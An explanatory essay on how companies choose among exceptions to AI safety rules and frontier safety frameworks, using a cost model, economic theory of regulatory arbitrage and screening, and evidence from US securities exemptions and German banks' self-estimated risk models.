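# Exemption shopping in AI safety rules: how companies choose among several exceptions

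## What exception paths are and when choosing among them becomes shopping

Exemption shopping means choosing among the exceptions to a requirement by which is least burdensome, rather than which best fits the facts. It can happen under any rule with more than one exception, and AI safety rules usually have several.

A company might want to release a new AI model next month. Its published policy promises that if a model can give real help to someone with a basic science degree who wants to build a biological weapon, the company will tighten security around the model and install filters against misuse before release. That work would take six months, and the test results are ambiguous. The company could argue that the model falls short of the capability level in the promise. It could read "release" narrowly, to mean a public launch but not sales to selected business customers. If the policy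 allows, it could point to a rival that already sells a comparable model with weaker safeguards. Or it could rewrite the policy. Any of these may let the company release the model on schedule without breaking a rule, but they differ a good deal in whom the company has to persuade and who finds out.

Each is an exception path, meaning a way for an actor to avoid a requirement that would otherwise apply while staying within the law or its own policy. A path's burden is all of its disadvantages to the user, including expense, delay, the risk of refusal, any conditions attached, publicity, and possible later penalties.

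### Frontier safety frameworks

The promise in this example belongs to a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy that links dangerous capabilities in its most advanced models to safeguards. The evaluation group METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it out that September, according to METR's survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and twelve companies had one by December 2025. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. Eight set conditions for halting development, and all twelve provide for their own revision. The policies began as voluntary documents, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management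 initiatives as voluntary. But since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which companies design their own risk practices and public bodies check them. The company therefore writes the text, including the exceptions, that the law then requires it to follow.

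### Six kinds of path

Exception paths in AI rules and company policies fall into six kinds. A scope exclusion is a definition or numerical threshold that leaves an actor or system outside the rule without anyone having to apply for an exemption. Under self-classification, the regulated party itself decides that the strict requirement does not apply. A waiver is permission from a named decision-maker not to meet a requirement that does apply. An emergency authorisation is temporary permission granted on weaker evidence than usual because of an urgent need, as with the Covid-19 vaccines. A competitor clause is a framework provision that lets a developer's safeguards depend on what rival developers do. Under the amendment path, a company avoids a commitment by changing the policy that contains it.

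| Path | Who decides | Evidence needed | Does the public learn of it? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope exclusion | Whoever drew the line; the company only measures itself against it | Usually nothing to file; the company keeps its own figures | Rarely, since a company outside the rule reports nothing | Until the company crosses the line or the line moves |
| Self-classification | The company | Its own tests or written assessment | Only where the rule demands registration or publication | Until the system changes or a regulator disagrees |
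| Waiver | A named official or body | An application with reasons specific to the case | Often, if the authority publishes its decisions | Usually a fixed term or a single case, often with conditions |
| Emergency authorisation | A public authority | Early data, plus a showing of urgent need | Usually | Until the need passes or full approval replaces it |
| Competitor clause | The company | Information about rivals' models and safeguards, which is often incomplete | Depends on the framework | As long as the rivals' conduct supports it |
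| Amendment path | The company's leadership or board | A reason, where the policy or the law asks for one | Usually, though readers may have to compare versions | Until the next amendment |

The entries describe the typical case, and some rules differ. In the opening example, the company that disputes its test results is classifying its own model, and reading "release" narrowly turns a definition into a scope exclusion. Neither requires an outsider's agreement in advance.

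*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found that final authority typically rests with the company's executives. A waiver, by contrast, requires an outsider's approval. For instance, the European AI Office can release a model that exceeds the numerical threshold in the EU's AI Act from the Act's heavier duties, but the developer has to convince the Office first.

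Unlike the other exception paths, competitor clauses depend on marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to a baseline, such as the risk that competitors' models already pose. When one developer lowers its safeguards, the baseline shifts for every developer with such a clause, so an exception can become available without any change to the written rules. Stelling and colleagues found several frameworks that measure risk against competitors or tie safeguards to competitors' behaviour.

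A waiver leaves the requirement in place for the next model, whereas an amendment removes or weakens it for all later models. A company that expects to meet the same obstacle again therefore has some reason to prefer an amendment, even if it attracts more attention.

### Violation, arbitrage and the choice of jurisdiction

A company breaks a rule when it does something the rule forbids and no exception covers. For example, a developer breaks the law if it trains a model above a legal threshold and reports a smaller number. A company that shops for exemptions stays within the rule. This distinction is less clear when the company wrote the rule itself. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under SB 53. They also found that most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development,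 which leaves little for a company to violate.

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies, while the activity's substance and risk stay much the same. It involves changing something about what the company does, whereas a company shopping for an exemption can leave its product unchanged and change only the argument it makes or the form it files.

The best-described examples in AI concern compute thresholds, which are legal thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and the EU's AI Act at 10^25. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) imagine a developer whose current model is below the threshold and who wants a stronger one. Training a new model from scratch would cross the threshold, but fine-tuning the existing one (training it further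 on a smaller, specially prepared dataset) might not, if the rule doesn't count that computation.

Other techniques save more. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using an existing model to train a new one can cut the computation by up to about ten times, so a model that would have needed 3 × 10^26 operations could need only about 3 × 10^25, well under the California threshold. A developer can also use less computation in training and more when the model answers questions. If the model uses 100 to 1,000 times more computation on its answers than the most efficient amount, the developer can usually cut training computation by a factor of about 100. Pistillo and Villalobos caution that these estimates rest on experiments that were not designed to measure such savings. Still, the estimates would have to be far too high before these techniques failed to bring a model of that size under the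 threshold.

A company engages in both arbitrage and shopping when it redesigns a model to reach a scope exclusion because every other exception path would cost more. The two can also occur separately, since arbitrage requires only one lighter rule and a company can't shop without at least two paths to choose between.

Forum shopping means choosing which rule-maker's rules apply. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, which SB 53 does not require. A developer that stayed out of Illinois to avoid this requirement would be forum shopping, while one that did business there but claimed its revenue was below the law's $500 million threshold would be using an exception path.

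### Why the same choice can be legitimate

Legislators and companies write exceptions for good reasons, and a company that uses one may be doing exactly what the drafters hoped.

A numerical threshold is only a rough proxy for the danger that a rule's drafters care about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Sara Hooker's argument that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Limits based on pretraining loss, which Kaplan (2026) discusses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, have the same problem. Pretraining loss measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. It does not depend on the second stage, in which the model learns to solve science problems and write code. A rule based on either number alone will let some dangerous models through. It will also hold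 up some harmless ones, which is one reason waivers exist.

Emergencies supply another reason, since the delay that a rule imposes can sometimes do more harm than the risk it guards against.

Compliance also has fixed costs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that obligations should be commensurate with risk and that organisations should have the resources to meet them. It treats thresholds as a standard way to focus on the entities that warrant attention. Suppose, for illustration, that writing a framework, testing models and reporting on them costs $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million revenue line, but half for a company with $10 million in revenue.

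A company is shopping among exceptions if it would have chosen a different path had all the available ones been equally burdensome. Using even the least burdensome exception is therefore not proof of shopping, since the company might have chosen it anyway. Shopping does the public no harm when the paths protect people equally well, because the company only saves money. It becomes a problem when the chosen path is less burdensome because it skips the evidence or scrutiny that made the requirement worth having.

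### What shopping looks like from outside

Outsiders cannot run that experiment with equal costs, so they have to look for traces. Four patterns would count as evidence.

Heavy use of the lightest path is the easiest sign of exemption shopping to find, but also the weakest. If nine in ten companies classify their own systems as low-risk and almost none apply for a waiver, perhaps most systems are low-risk. This figure is informative only for companies that could have used either path, and few regulators keep a list of those companies.

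Displacement, the movement of users to another exception path after one closes or becomes stricter, is better evidence of shopping. Suppose 300 companies hold waivers, the regulator abolishes the waiver, and within a year 250 of them have classified themselves out of the rule. Ending the waiver did not change their products, so either they qualified for both paths all along and had picked the more convenient one, or they do not qualify now. Some will have done nothing wrong, since a company with two valid grounds may rely on either, but a sudden shift on that scale is hard to explain by the merits of each case.

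Clustering just below a threshold suggests that companies are deliberately staying under it. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, expects this with the EU's compute threshold because she thinks it gives developers a reason to adjust models to fall under it without making them less dangerous. Detecting such clustering requires the full distribution of models, not just evidence that many fall below the threshold, to check for an unusual number just under it and a gap just above it.

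In the last pattern, a company routinely renews a temporary permission. A long emergency can justify several renewals, so the number of renewals matters less than whether the company has done any work towards the full requirement in the meantime. A company using the permission as a stopgap should be getting closer to meeting that requirement.

All of this works best with a large number of cases. Twelve published frameworks are too few for a good statistical sample, so evidence about the leading AI developers mostly has to come from following individual decisions closely.

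Even a clear pattern does not establish a company's motive. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and some commitments became vaguer. The researchers could not tell whether the companies had learned that the old wording was badly calibrated or wanted more leeway. Internal practice might not have changed at all. Anthropic, by contrast, explained at length why it removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

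According to the law firm Freshfields, SB 53 now requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. Anthropic also posts marked-up comparisons of successive versions of its policy, three of which took effect between April 29 and July 8, 2026. Readers can therefore see every altered word and the official reason for it, but a published reason doesn't rule out shopping, since a company that was shopping would publish one too.

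A recent disclosure illustrates how little an outsider can conclude. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, which is the threshold in SB 53. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cited the statement and added that the count includes the later stages of training.

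This is weak evidence of clustering, because the same statement says that many of the models used "considerably less", rather than just under the threshold, and every developer wants cheaper training regardless of the law. Staying below the threshold would also bring only a partial legal benefit, since SB 53 covers a developer that has trained even one model above it. Some incentive remains, because the duty to publish a report at release applies only to models that are themselves above the threshold. Establishing whether developers stayed below it deliberately would require the training compute figure for each model, and probably the internal messages in which engineers decided when to stop.

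## How a company weighs one path against another

A company with several exception paths open to it can compare them by adding up what each would cost. The burden of a path has five parts:

burden = direct cost + (delay × value of time) + (chance of refusal × cost of falling back) + expected penalty + cost of publicity and conditions

Direct cost covers staff time, lawyers, testing and fees. Delay matters because a product earns nothing until it goes on sale. Where an official can refuse, the company also has to allow for the cost of its next step. The expected penalty is the chance that a regulator or court later rejects the company's choice, multiplied by the loss that would follow. Publicity may put off customers or prompt questions from legislators. Conditions, such as a limit on who may use the model, make the permission worth less.

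If the company takes the least burdensome path open to it, the burden of that path determines how strict the rule is in practice. This can differ between two companies under the same law, since a lost week or a bad headline may hurt one far more than the other.

### An invented example

Suppose a company has a model ready for release and loses $5 million for every week it waits. (All the numbers here are invented.) Full compliance would cost $10 million and take 12 weeks. A waiver application would cost $2 million and take 3 weeks, with a 30% chance that the authority refuses and the company then has to comply in full. Classifying the model as low-risk would cost $1 million and take no time, but there is a 10% chance that a regulator later overturns the classification, which would cost the company $100 million. For simplicity, the example leaves out the costs of publicity and conditions.

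| Path | Direct cost | Delay | Refusal | Later penalty | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | $10m | 12 × $5m = $60m | None | None | $70m |
| Waiver | $2m | 3 × $5m = $15m | 30% × $70m = $21m | None | $38m |
| Self-classification | $1m | None | None | 10% × $100m = $10m | $11m |

On paper the rule costs $70 million, but its effective stringency is $11 million because the company will classify its own model. If legislators abolish self-classification, effective stringency rises only to $38 million, because the company will apply for a waiver instead. Stricter enforcement raises effective stringency more gradually, by $1 million for each percentage point added to the chance of a reversal, so self-classification stays cheapest until that chance passes 37%.

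Making the requirement stricter may achieve nothing. If extra safety work doubled the burden of full compliance to $140 million, the company would still choose self-classification, which would still cost $11 million. The extra work would matter only after legislators closed self-classification, and then only because it would make a refused waiver application more expensive, raising the burden of the waiver from $38 million to $59 million.

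Most of the $70 million is the cost of delay, and a more patient company would rank the paths differently. If waiting cost nothing, the waiver would cost $5 million, full compliance $10 million and self-classification $11 million. Self-classification becomes the cheapest path once each week of delay costs more than about $900,000, so developers racing each other to release have the most reason to use it.

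Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, cite estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act can cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. The Act's highest fines reach €35 million or 7% of a company's global revenue. Yew and her co-authors argue that these costs and fines together give companies a reason to escape as many requirements as they can while keeping to the letter of the law. They also concede that few such cases were on record by mid-2025, and they often rely on precedents from other industries.

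The chance of a penalty is probably the hardest number for a company to estimate, and there are reasons to expect it to be low. Few cases reach a judge, and Partnoy (2019) points out in *The Law of Two Prices* that regulators may miss wrongdoing and have limited money to pursue what they find.

Companies also differ in how closely they follow this formula. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, argues that economics and technology have turned such calculation from a minor part of compliance work into a central one. If he is right, the formula describes a habit that companies acquired over time.

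### Fleischer's theory of regulatory arbitrage

A company can also create a cheaper path by changing its product or its deals. The law professor Victor Fleischer gave the main account of this in *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). According to its abstract, reproduced on TaxProf Blog (2010), arbitrage exploits a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment.

Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, recounts Fleischer's example of a company that would run best as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax. The move is rational as long as the tax saving exceeds the extra cost of operating under less suitable company law.

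The same test applies to a company that redesigns an AI product. In the invented example, changing the model to escape the rule would be worthwhile if it cost less than $11 million. Yew and colleagues suggest one such change for the EU. A company could place a person between the system and its final decision, and argue that the system lacks the autonomy that the AI Act's definition requires. The change would cost the company that person's salary. The system may remain almost as dangerous, since people tend to rely too heavily on a computer's advice.

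The theory also has to explain why companies leave so many gaps between laws unexploited. Fleischer lists five constraints, which Pollman summarises. Legal constraints include anti-avoidance rules, which let a court judge a deal by its substance rather than its form. Transaction costs include finding a partner, bargaining and monitoring the result. Professional constraints come from lawyers who don't want to damage their reputations by approving an aggressive scheme, and ethical constraints come from those lawyers' sense of what they ought to advise. Political constraints affect large companies because they deal with the same officials and legislators for years and may need their goodwill for something more valuable.

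Fleischer himself doubted that the professional and ethical constraints do much to limit arbitrage, given how common it is. Jordan Barry, another legal scholar, agreed that they are far from perfect but thought they push deals from one structure to another.

These constraints were identified for corporate deals, and several of them seem weaker when a company chooses among exceptions to AI safety rules. Transaction costs can make a complicated tax scheme impractical, but a company that classifies its own model doesn't have to negotiate with anyone. Anti-avoidance rules work only if someone writes them, and a company has little reason to include one in its own safety policy. The main remaining constraints are reputation and politics, which have an effect only if outsiders find out which exception the company used.

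Even then the effect may be slow. The ride-hailing company Uber, Pollman's main example, kept its fares low by treating drivers as contractors and avoiding taxi regulation. Founded in 2009, it was valued at $69 billion in 2016. In 2017, after a run of scandals, London's transport authority declined to give it a new licence, citing software that Uber had used elsewhere to evade law enforcement and failings that affected public safety. Uber won a shorter licence on appeal the next year, after agreeing to share traffic data, report alleged crimes and accept an independent board for its British business. Given the authority's stated reasons, the episode is weak evidence that arbitrage alone would have led it to refuse the licence.

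A path with low regulatory costs stays just as attractive when many companies use it. When traders exploit a price difference between two identical goods, their buying and selling closes the gap, but Partnoy argues that a gap in regulatory costs persists. In his example, a bank that owns a $100 share also bears $1 in regulatory costs, while an equivalent derivative carries only 50 cents. The difference remains until a political process changes the rule, no matter how many banks switch to the derivative. Waivers can become somewhat less attractive with heavy use, because more applicants can lengthen the queue.

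### When a choice of paths sorts companies well

One economic argument for deliberately offering companies a choice is that managers usually know more about their company than the regulator does, and their choices can reveal some of what they know.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole worked this out in 1986 for a government that buys from, or regulates, a monopoly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014), the background paper to Tirole's Nobel prize, explains the model. The regulator can see what the firm spends, but not whether its costs are naturally high or how hard its manager has worked to reduce them. A fixed price rewards the firm for cutting costs, since it keeps whatever it saves. But a fixed price high enough to keep a high-cost firm in business gives a low-cost firm a large profit that it did little to earn. Reimbursing all costs avoids that profit but gives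 the firm no reason to economise.

Laffont and Tirole's solution is a menu of contracts. For example, a regulator might offer a choice between a fixed $100 million and reimbursement of whatever the firm spends. A firm that can do the job for $80 million takes the fixed price and keeps $20 million. A firm with costs of $120 million would lose $20 million under the fixed price, so it chooses reimbursement. The regulator can then tell from their choices which firm has lower costs. The best menu contains many contracts and is hard to calculate, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites a result by the economist William Rogerson that, under certain assumptions, a menu of these two types secures at least three quarters of the best menu's benefit.

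Exceptions to a safety rule could work in the same way. A single rule for everybody would impose $70 million on harmless models and dangerous ones alike. An exception can spare the harmless ones, without an inspector having to examine every model, if its conditions are cheap for companies that qualify and costly for those that do not. Economists call this screening. If full compliance costs every company the same, the condition is:

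burden of the exception if the company qualifies < burden of full compliance < burden of the exception if it does not qualify

The EU AI Act's research exemption covers AI systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research. A university laboratory gives up very little by forgoing commercial use, but a company would lose its market. This condition should discourage companies from claiming the exemption, but only if they can't meet it merely by calling their work research. Yew and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's account of whaling, in which Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in the international rules. Japan evidently gave up very little by calling its hunt research.

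Waivers can be defended in a similar way. *Discretionary Exemptions from Environmental Regulation* (2019) models an official who can relax pollution limits for individual firms. Exempting the firms with the highest clean-up costs can achieve a given level of environmental quality for less money, and a temporary exemption can help while the technology improves. Both results hold only if the official is fully informed and wants what is best for the public. If industry has captured the official, the same discretion can allow too much pollution.

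Exceptions may help even when companies change their behaviour to fit them. Partnoy notes that a way around an inefficient main rule can save money without harming the public. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models a rule that exempts firms below a certain level of output. Some firms shrink to the threshold. Each unit they produce then does more harm, because the safeguards no longer apply, but they produce fewer units. Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units with a harm of 1 each, but would make 40 units with a harm of 2 each if it were exempt. Shrinking would reduce total harm from 100 to 80. Kaplow finds that the incentive to shrink can be too weak or too strong.

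A developer that trains a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold might reduce risk in the same way, but not if the model reaches the same abilities as a larger one through the techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos describe, such as using more computation when it answers questions.

In the worked example, however, the screening condition fails. If the company's model is dangerous and does not qualify as low-risk, classifying it as low-risk anyway still costs only $11 million, against $70 million for full compliance. To make full compliance cheaper, the regulator would have to overturn more than 69% of false classifications. If it still caught only 10%, the loss would have to exceed $690 million.

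The waiver would screen companies better if the authority could recognise dangerous models. A company with such a model would prefer full compliance to applying for the waiver once the chance of refusal passed about 76%. But this makes no difference while self-classification remains open, because companies with dangerous models will choose it and never apply for the waiver. A menu of exceptions screens properly only if these companies prefer full compliance to every exception on it.

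Fees, paperwork and delays that fall equally on every company can't separate safe companies from dangerous ones. They mostly sort companies by how much they expect to earn. For example, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* reports that uncoordinated oversight by several agencies stops marginal takeovers and lets the strategically superior ones through. Those deals bring the most benefit to the companies involved but aren't necessarily the safest for others.

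A condition can also give companies the right incentive but make it too weak to matter. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, used a menu called the Information Quality Incentive to encourage network companies to forecast their spending accurately. In theory, a company was always better off if its forecast matched its spending. *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018), a set of Ofgem workshop slides, describes one version in which a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million received only £0.3 million less than if it had forecast accurately (£12.1 million instead of £12.4 million). Forecasts were systematically higher than the companies' expected costs, and Ofgem began looking for a better design. It acknowledged that part of the gap could reflect real efficiencies.

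Screening is also harder with AI because the developer may not have the information that the menu is meant to reveal. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the manager knows the firm's true costs. A developer with ambiguous test results may not know whether its AI model is dangerous, and will then probably choose the lighter path in good faith.

### Why a company may choose a stricter path

Sometimes a company chooses a path with a higher average cost to avoid the risk of a loss it could not survive. In the worked example, which compares averages, self-classification usually costs $1 million, but one time in ten it costs $101 million. The waiver costs $17 million if the authority agrees and $87 million if it refuses. Full compliance always costs $70 million. A company that could not survive a loss of more than $90 million might therefore apply for the waiver, and one that could not survive a loss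 of more than $80 million might comply in full.

Thin reserves can also make a company less cautious. If it has only $20 million to lose, a $100 million penalty costs its owners at most $20 million, and the burden of self-classification drops from $11 million to $3 million. Kaplow notes that fines and lawsuits may deter small firms less because they often can't pay. A poorly funded company may be cautious if its managers care more about its survival, and reckless if they care more about its owners' average return.

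Many companies with ample funds also value legal certainty, particularly before they sign a long contract or raise money. A Cato Institute article attributes some of Delaware's appeal to its expert judges and many precedents, which make lawsuits easier to predict. But Delaware's courts predictably shield directors from liability, so the state's popularity doesn't show that companies would accept a stricter rule in return for certainty.

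Leniency and legal certainty may conflict in the EU's AI sandboxes, where companies develop and test AI systems under a regulator's supervision and guidance. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will shop among national sandboxes, and warns that differences in how the sandboxes treat core compliance questions would reduce legal certainty. One authority's lenient reading of the law is less useful if another authority may reject it. A company that plans to sell across Europe therefore has some reason to choose a stricter sandbox whose conclusions other authorities are likely to accept.

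Customer demand can make the stricter path more profitable. A hospital buying an AI system may want evidence that someone other than the seller has examined it, and a company that classified its own system may have none to offer. In the worked example, full compliance costs $59 million more than self-classification, so it is the better choice if it brings in more than $59 million in additional profit. This pressure is likely to be strongest for risks that customers bear themselves. Pollman cites research suggesting that companies suffer less reputational damage in the market when they harm third parties than when they harm customers. The victims of a biological weapon built with a model's help would mostly be third parties.

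The risk of later liability raises the expected penalty for using an exception. Even if no regulator ever questions the exception, someone injured by the product may sue years later, and a record of thorough tests and safeguards would help the company defend itself. How much this matters depends partly on who makes the decision, because an executive who expects to leave in two years has less reason to worry about a lawsuit in ten.

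A company may also want to influence future rules. Pollman observes that Uber relied on ambiguities in employment law but tried to change transport law, because most cities' taxi rules were too restrictive for its business. Uber wanted looser rules, but a company that already meets a strict standard can gain if that standard becomes law. It has already paid most of the compliance costs that its rivals would still face, and it can cite its own practice as proof that the standard is workable. Large developers gain the most, because the fixed costs of compliance are hardest for smaller competitors to bear.

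## Evidence from finance: choosing among exemptions, risk models and supervisors

Financial regulators record thousands of choices among exception paths every year, along with the money involved, so finance is a good place to check whether companies behave as the cost formula predicts. A study can support any one of three claims without settling the others: that one path is less burdensome than another, that companies choose it for that reason, and that their choice adds risk.

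### The menu of securities exemptions

A US company that wants to sell shares or bonds to the public normally has to register the offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, and can't sell them until the registration takes effect. To avoid registering, it can choose from several exemptions, each with its own conditions.

Rule 506(b) lets a company raise any amount, as long as it doesn't advertise and sells to no more than 35 non-accredited investors in any 90-day period. Accredited investors are those who pass a test of wealth, income or expertise. About 13% of the US population qualifies, according to the SEC's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate for Small Business*. Rule 506(c), which dates from 2013, also has no ceiling and permits advertising, but every buyer has to be accredited and the company has to take reasonable steps to verify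 this. Both rules are part of Regulation D, and a company using either one sends the SEC a notice within 15 days of its first sale.

Regulation A and Regulation Crowdfunding let companies sell to ordinary investors but cap how much they can raise. Under Regulation A, the SEC has to clear the company's offering document before any sale. Regulation A has two tiers, and companies in the higher one also file annual and half-yearly reports. A company using Regulation Crowdfunding has to sell through an online intermediary registered with the SEC, publish information about its business and directors, and report every year.

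The amounts in the table come from the staff report and cover operating companies in the year to June 2025. The number of offerings comes from the SEC's *Market Statistics of Exempt Offerings under Regulations A, D, and Crowdfunding* (2025), which does not split Regulation D by rule.

| Exemption | Most a company can raise in 12 months | Main conditions | Amount raised | Offerings in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
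| Rule 506(b) | No limit | No advertising; few non-accredited buyers | $378 billion | 32,554 for all of Regulation D |
| Rule 506(c) | No limit | Every buyer accredited, with verification | $24 billion | Included in the figure above |
| Regulation A | $20 million (Tier 1) or $75 million (Tier 2) | SEC clears the offering document first | $1.2 billion | 102 |
| Regulation Crowdfunding | $5 million | Sale through a registered intermediary; public disclosures | $235 million | 552 |

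Companies raised about 16 times as much under Rule 506(b) as under Rule 506(c), and eight times as much as in initial public offerings. The gap is even wider for pooled funds, such as venture capital funds, which raised $1.9 trillion under 506(b) and $100 billion under 506(c). The Regulation D count is probably too low because a company keeps its exemption even if it never files the notice.

Rule 506(b), the exemption with the least paperwork, is by far the most popular, but that is weak evidence of exemption shopping. An established venture capital fund already knows its investors and gains little from advertising, so it would probably use Rule 506(b) even if every exemption were equally burdensome.

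Many companies have chosen Rule 506 when they could have used another exemption. An earlier SEC study of offerings since 2009 found that Rule 506 accounted for 99% of the money raised under Regulation D, even though more than two thirds of the issuers that were not funds were raising little enough to use Rule 504 or Rule 505 (since repealed). A plausible reason is that Rule 506 let them avoid dealing with dozens of state regulators. A company using Rule 504 must comply with the securities laws of each state where it sells, whereas federal law largely frees Rule 506 offerings from state review.

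Regulation A offers a similar example. Tier 2 has stricter requirements for financial statements and more reporting than Tier 1, but freewritings.law's *SEC Releases Data on Regulation A and Regulation Crowdfunding Offerings* (2025) notes that Tier 2 offerings are exempt from state rules. About four fifths of the offerings that the SEC cleared from 2015 to 2024 were in Tier 2. The typical Regulation A company looked for investors in 43 states, so complying with state rules under Tier 1 could have taken a great deal of extra work. Some companies had to use Tier 2 because they were raising more than $20 million. For the others, the tier with heavier federal requirements may well have been cheaper overall.

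Reputation can also affect which exemption a company chooses. According to the SEC's *45th Annual Report on the Forum* (2026), some speakers at the March 2026 forum said that crowdfunding carries a stigma. As one remedy, they discussed gathering the small investors into a single entity, so that the company deals with one shareholder instead of hundreds. A company that expects to approach venture capital funds later might avoid crowdfunding because of the stigma, even if the paperwork cost nothing.

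These figures show that some exemptions are less burdensome than others, and they are consistent with companies choosing the lighter ones. The figures don't show whether investors lost more money as a result.

### An easier rule in March 2025

In March 2025, SEC staff made one exemption, Rule 506(c), less burdensome to use while its other conditions stayed the same. This is close to an experiment that outsiders usually can't run. Until then, a company using the rule often had to ask investors for private financial records or a letter from a professional who knew their finances. Goodwin's *New SEC No-Action Letter Eases Burden on General Solicitations* (2025) describes the simpler method, in which a company can rely on a large minimum investment, $200,000 for an individual or $1 million for an institution, together with certain written statements from the investor. Goodwin, a law firm, expected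 more companies and funds to use the rule.

If verification had been deterring issuers from using Rule 506(c), money should have moved there from Rule 506(b) once a simpler method of verification was available. *SEC's No-Action Relief Transforms Private Capital Fundraising Under Rule 506*, by another law firm, Haynes Boone, blamed verification for the limited use of 506(c). It quoted SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce's November 2024 figures of about $169 billion a year under 506(c) and $2.7 trillion under 506(b), which give 506(c) a 6% share. In the year to June 2025, companies and funds together raised $124 billion under 506(c), or about 5% of the total. These figures show no sign of growth, but the simpler method was available for only the last three and a half months of that year.

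Full-year totals for 2025 are inconclusive because they combine the two rules. Mondo Visione reported that Regulation D offerings rose from 32,554 to 34,553 and the money raised rose from $2.1 trillion to $2.4 trillion.

Even a large increase would be hard to interpret, because the amounts vary widely for other reasons. In the year to June 2019, issuers raised $210 billion under Rule 506(c) and $1.4 trillion under Rule 506(b), according to Securities Law Blog. Rule 506(c)'s share of the combined total was therefore 13%, more than double the later figure, although verification was no easier then. Operating companies raised $170 billion under Rule 506(b) in the year to June 2024 (freewritings.law, 2024) and more than twice that in the following year, with no comparable change in the rule.

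A better test would compare offerings with minimum investments of at least $200,000 to those with lower minimums, because the simpler method helps only the first group. An unusual number of offerings with a minimum of exactly $200,000 would be stronger evidence, since it would show companies redesigning their offerings to qualify. The comparison gets harder with time because SEC staff keep adjusting the rule. In February 2026, Commissioner Mark Uyeda welcomed the clarity of new guidance that lets a company verify different buyers in different ways within one offering (Uyeda, 2026). In July, the staff extended the simpler method to securities that exist as digital tokens (*New CFI Regarding Rule 506(c) Offerings of Tokenized Securities*, 2026).

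### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. More capital makes a bank safer, but banks usually want to hold less. Since Germany introduced the international standard Basel II in 2007, German banks have had two ways to calculate how much capital they need. Under the standard approach, the requirement does not depend on the bank's own view of a borrower. Under the model-based approach, the bank estimates each borrower's chance of failing to repay within a year, called the probability of default, and a lower estimate reduces the capital requirement.

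The model-based approach works much like self-classification, except that supervisors must approve each model before the bank can use it. It is also expensive to set up. Many banks run more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. In Germany, only the largest banks adopted the approach, and they then wanted to move all their loans to it as soon as possible. This fits the cost formula, since a large bank can spread the high fixed cost over many loans and save capital on each one.

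Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used German central bank records of individual loans to find out what happened to the estimates. Their method works because supervisors happened to approve the models for one group of loans at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under each approach. A manufacturer might have borrowed from two large banks. One had already moved its loan to the model-based approach, and the other was still waiting for approval. Both banks estimated the chance that the manufacturer would default in the next year, but only the first bank's capital requirement depended on its estimate.

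For the same borrower in the same year, the estimates that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than those that did not. If the bank that was still waiting put the risk at 1%, the other would typically report between 0.71% and 0.78%. A difference of this size changes the capital requirement for a borrower of median risk by 12.5% to 17.5%.

Losses on the loans with the lower estimates were similar or higher, and so were the interest rates that banks charged, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk and priced it in. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues found that the models underpredicted actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. They calculated that replacing the banks' estimates with actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

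Behn and colleagues also found that banks underestimated risk most for borrowers with a low reported risk, where a small reduction in the estimate saves a relatively large amount of capital. Reported risks for the same borrower were also lower at banks that were short of capital and at banks for which lending made up a large part of the business. Unintentional modelling errors would not obviously produce this pattern.

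The underestimation was concentrated in new lending. For loans made in the year after the reform, the models underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about 1 point more in 2010, than for loans made in the year before it. When an existing borrower moved from one approach to the other, the estimate did not change significantly, so the banks don't seem to have lowered their estimates for existing borrowers.

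Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. One possible mechanism is that banks leave unfavorable information out of the model. A loan officer may have doubts about a borrower's management, but the bank has less reason to record them if doing so raises its capital requirement. A supervisor who checks the model's mathematics would not detect the omission.

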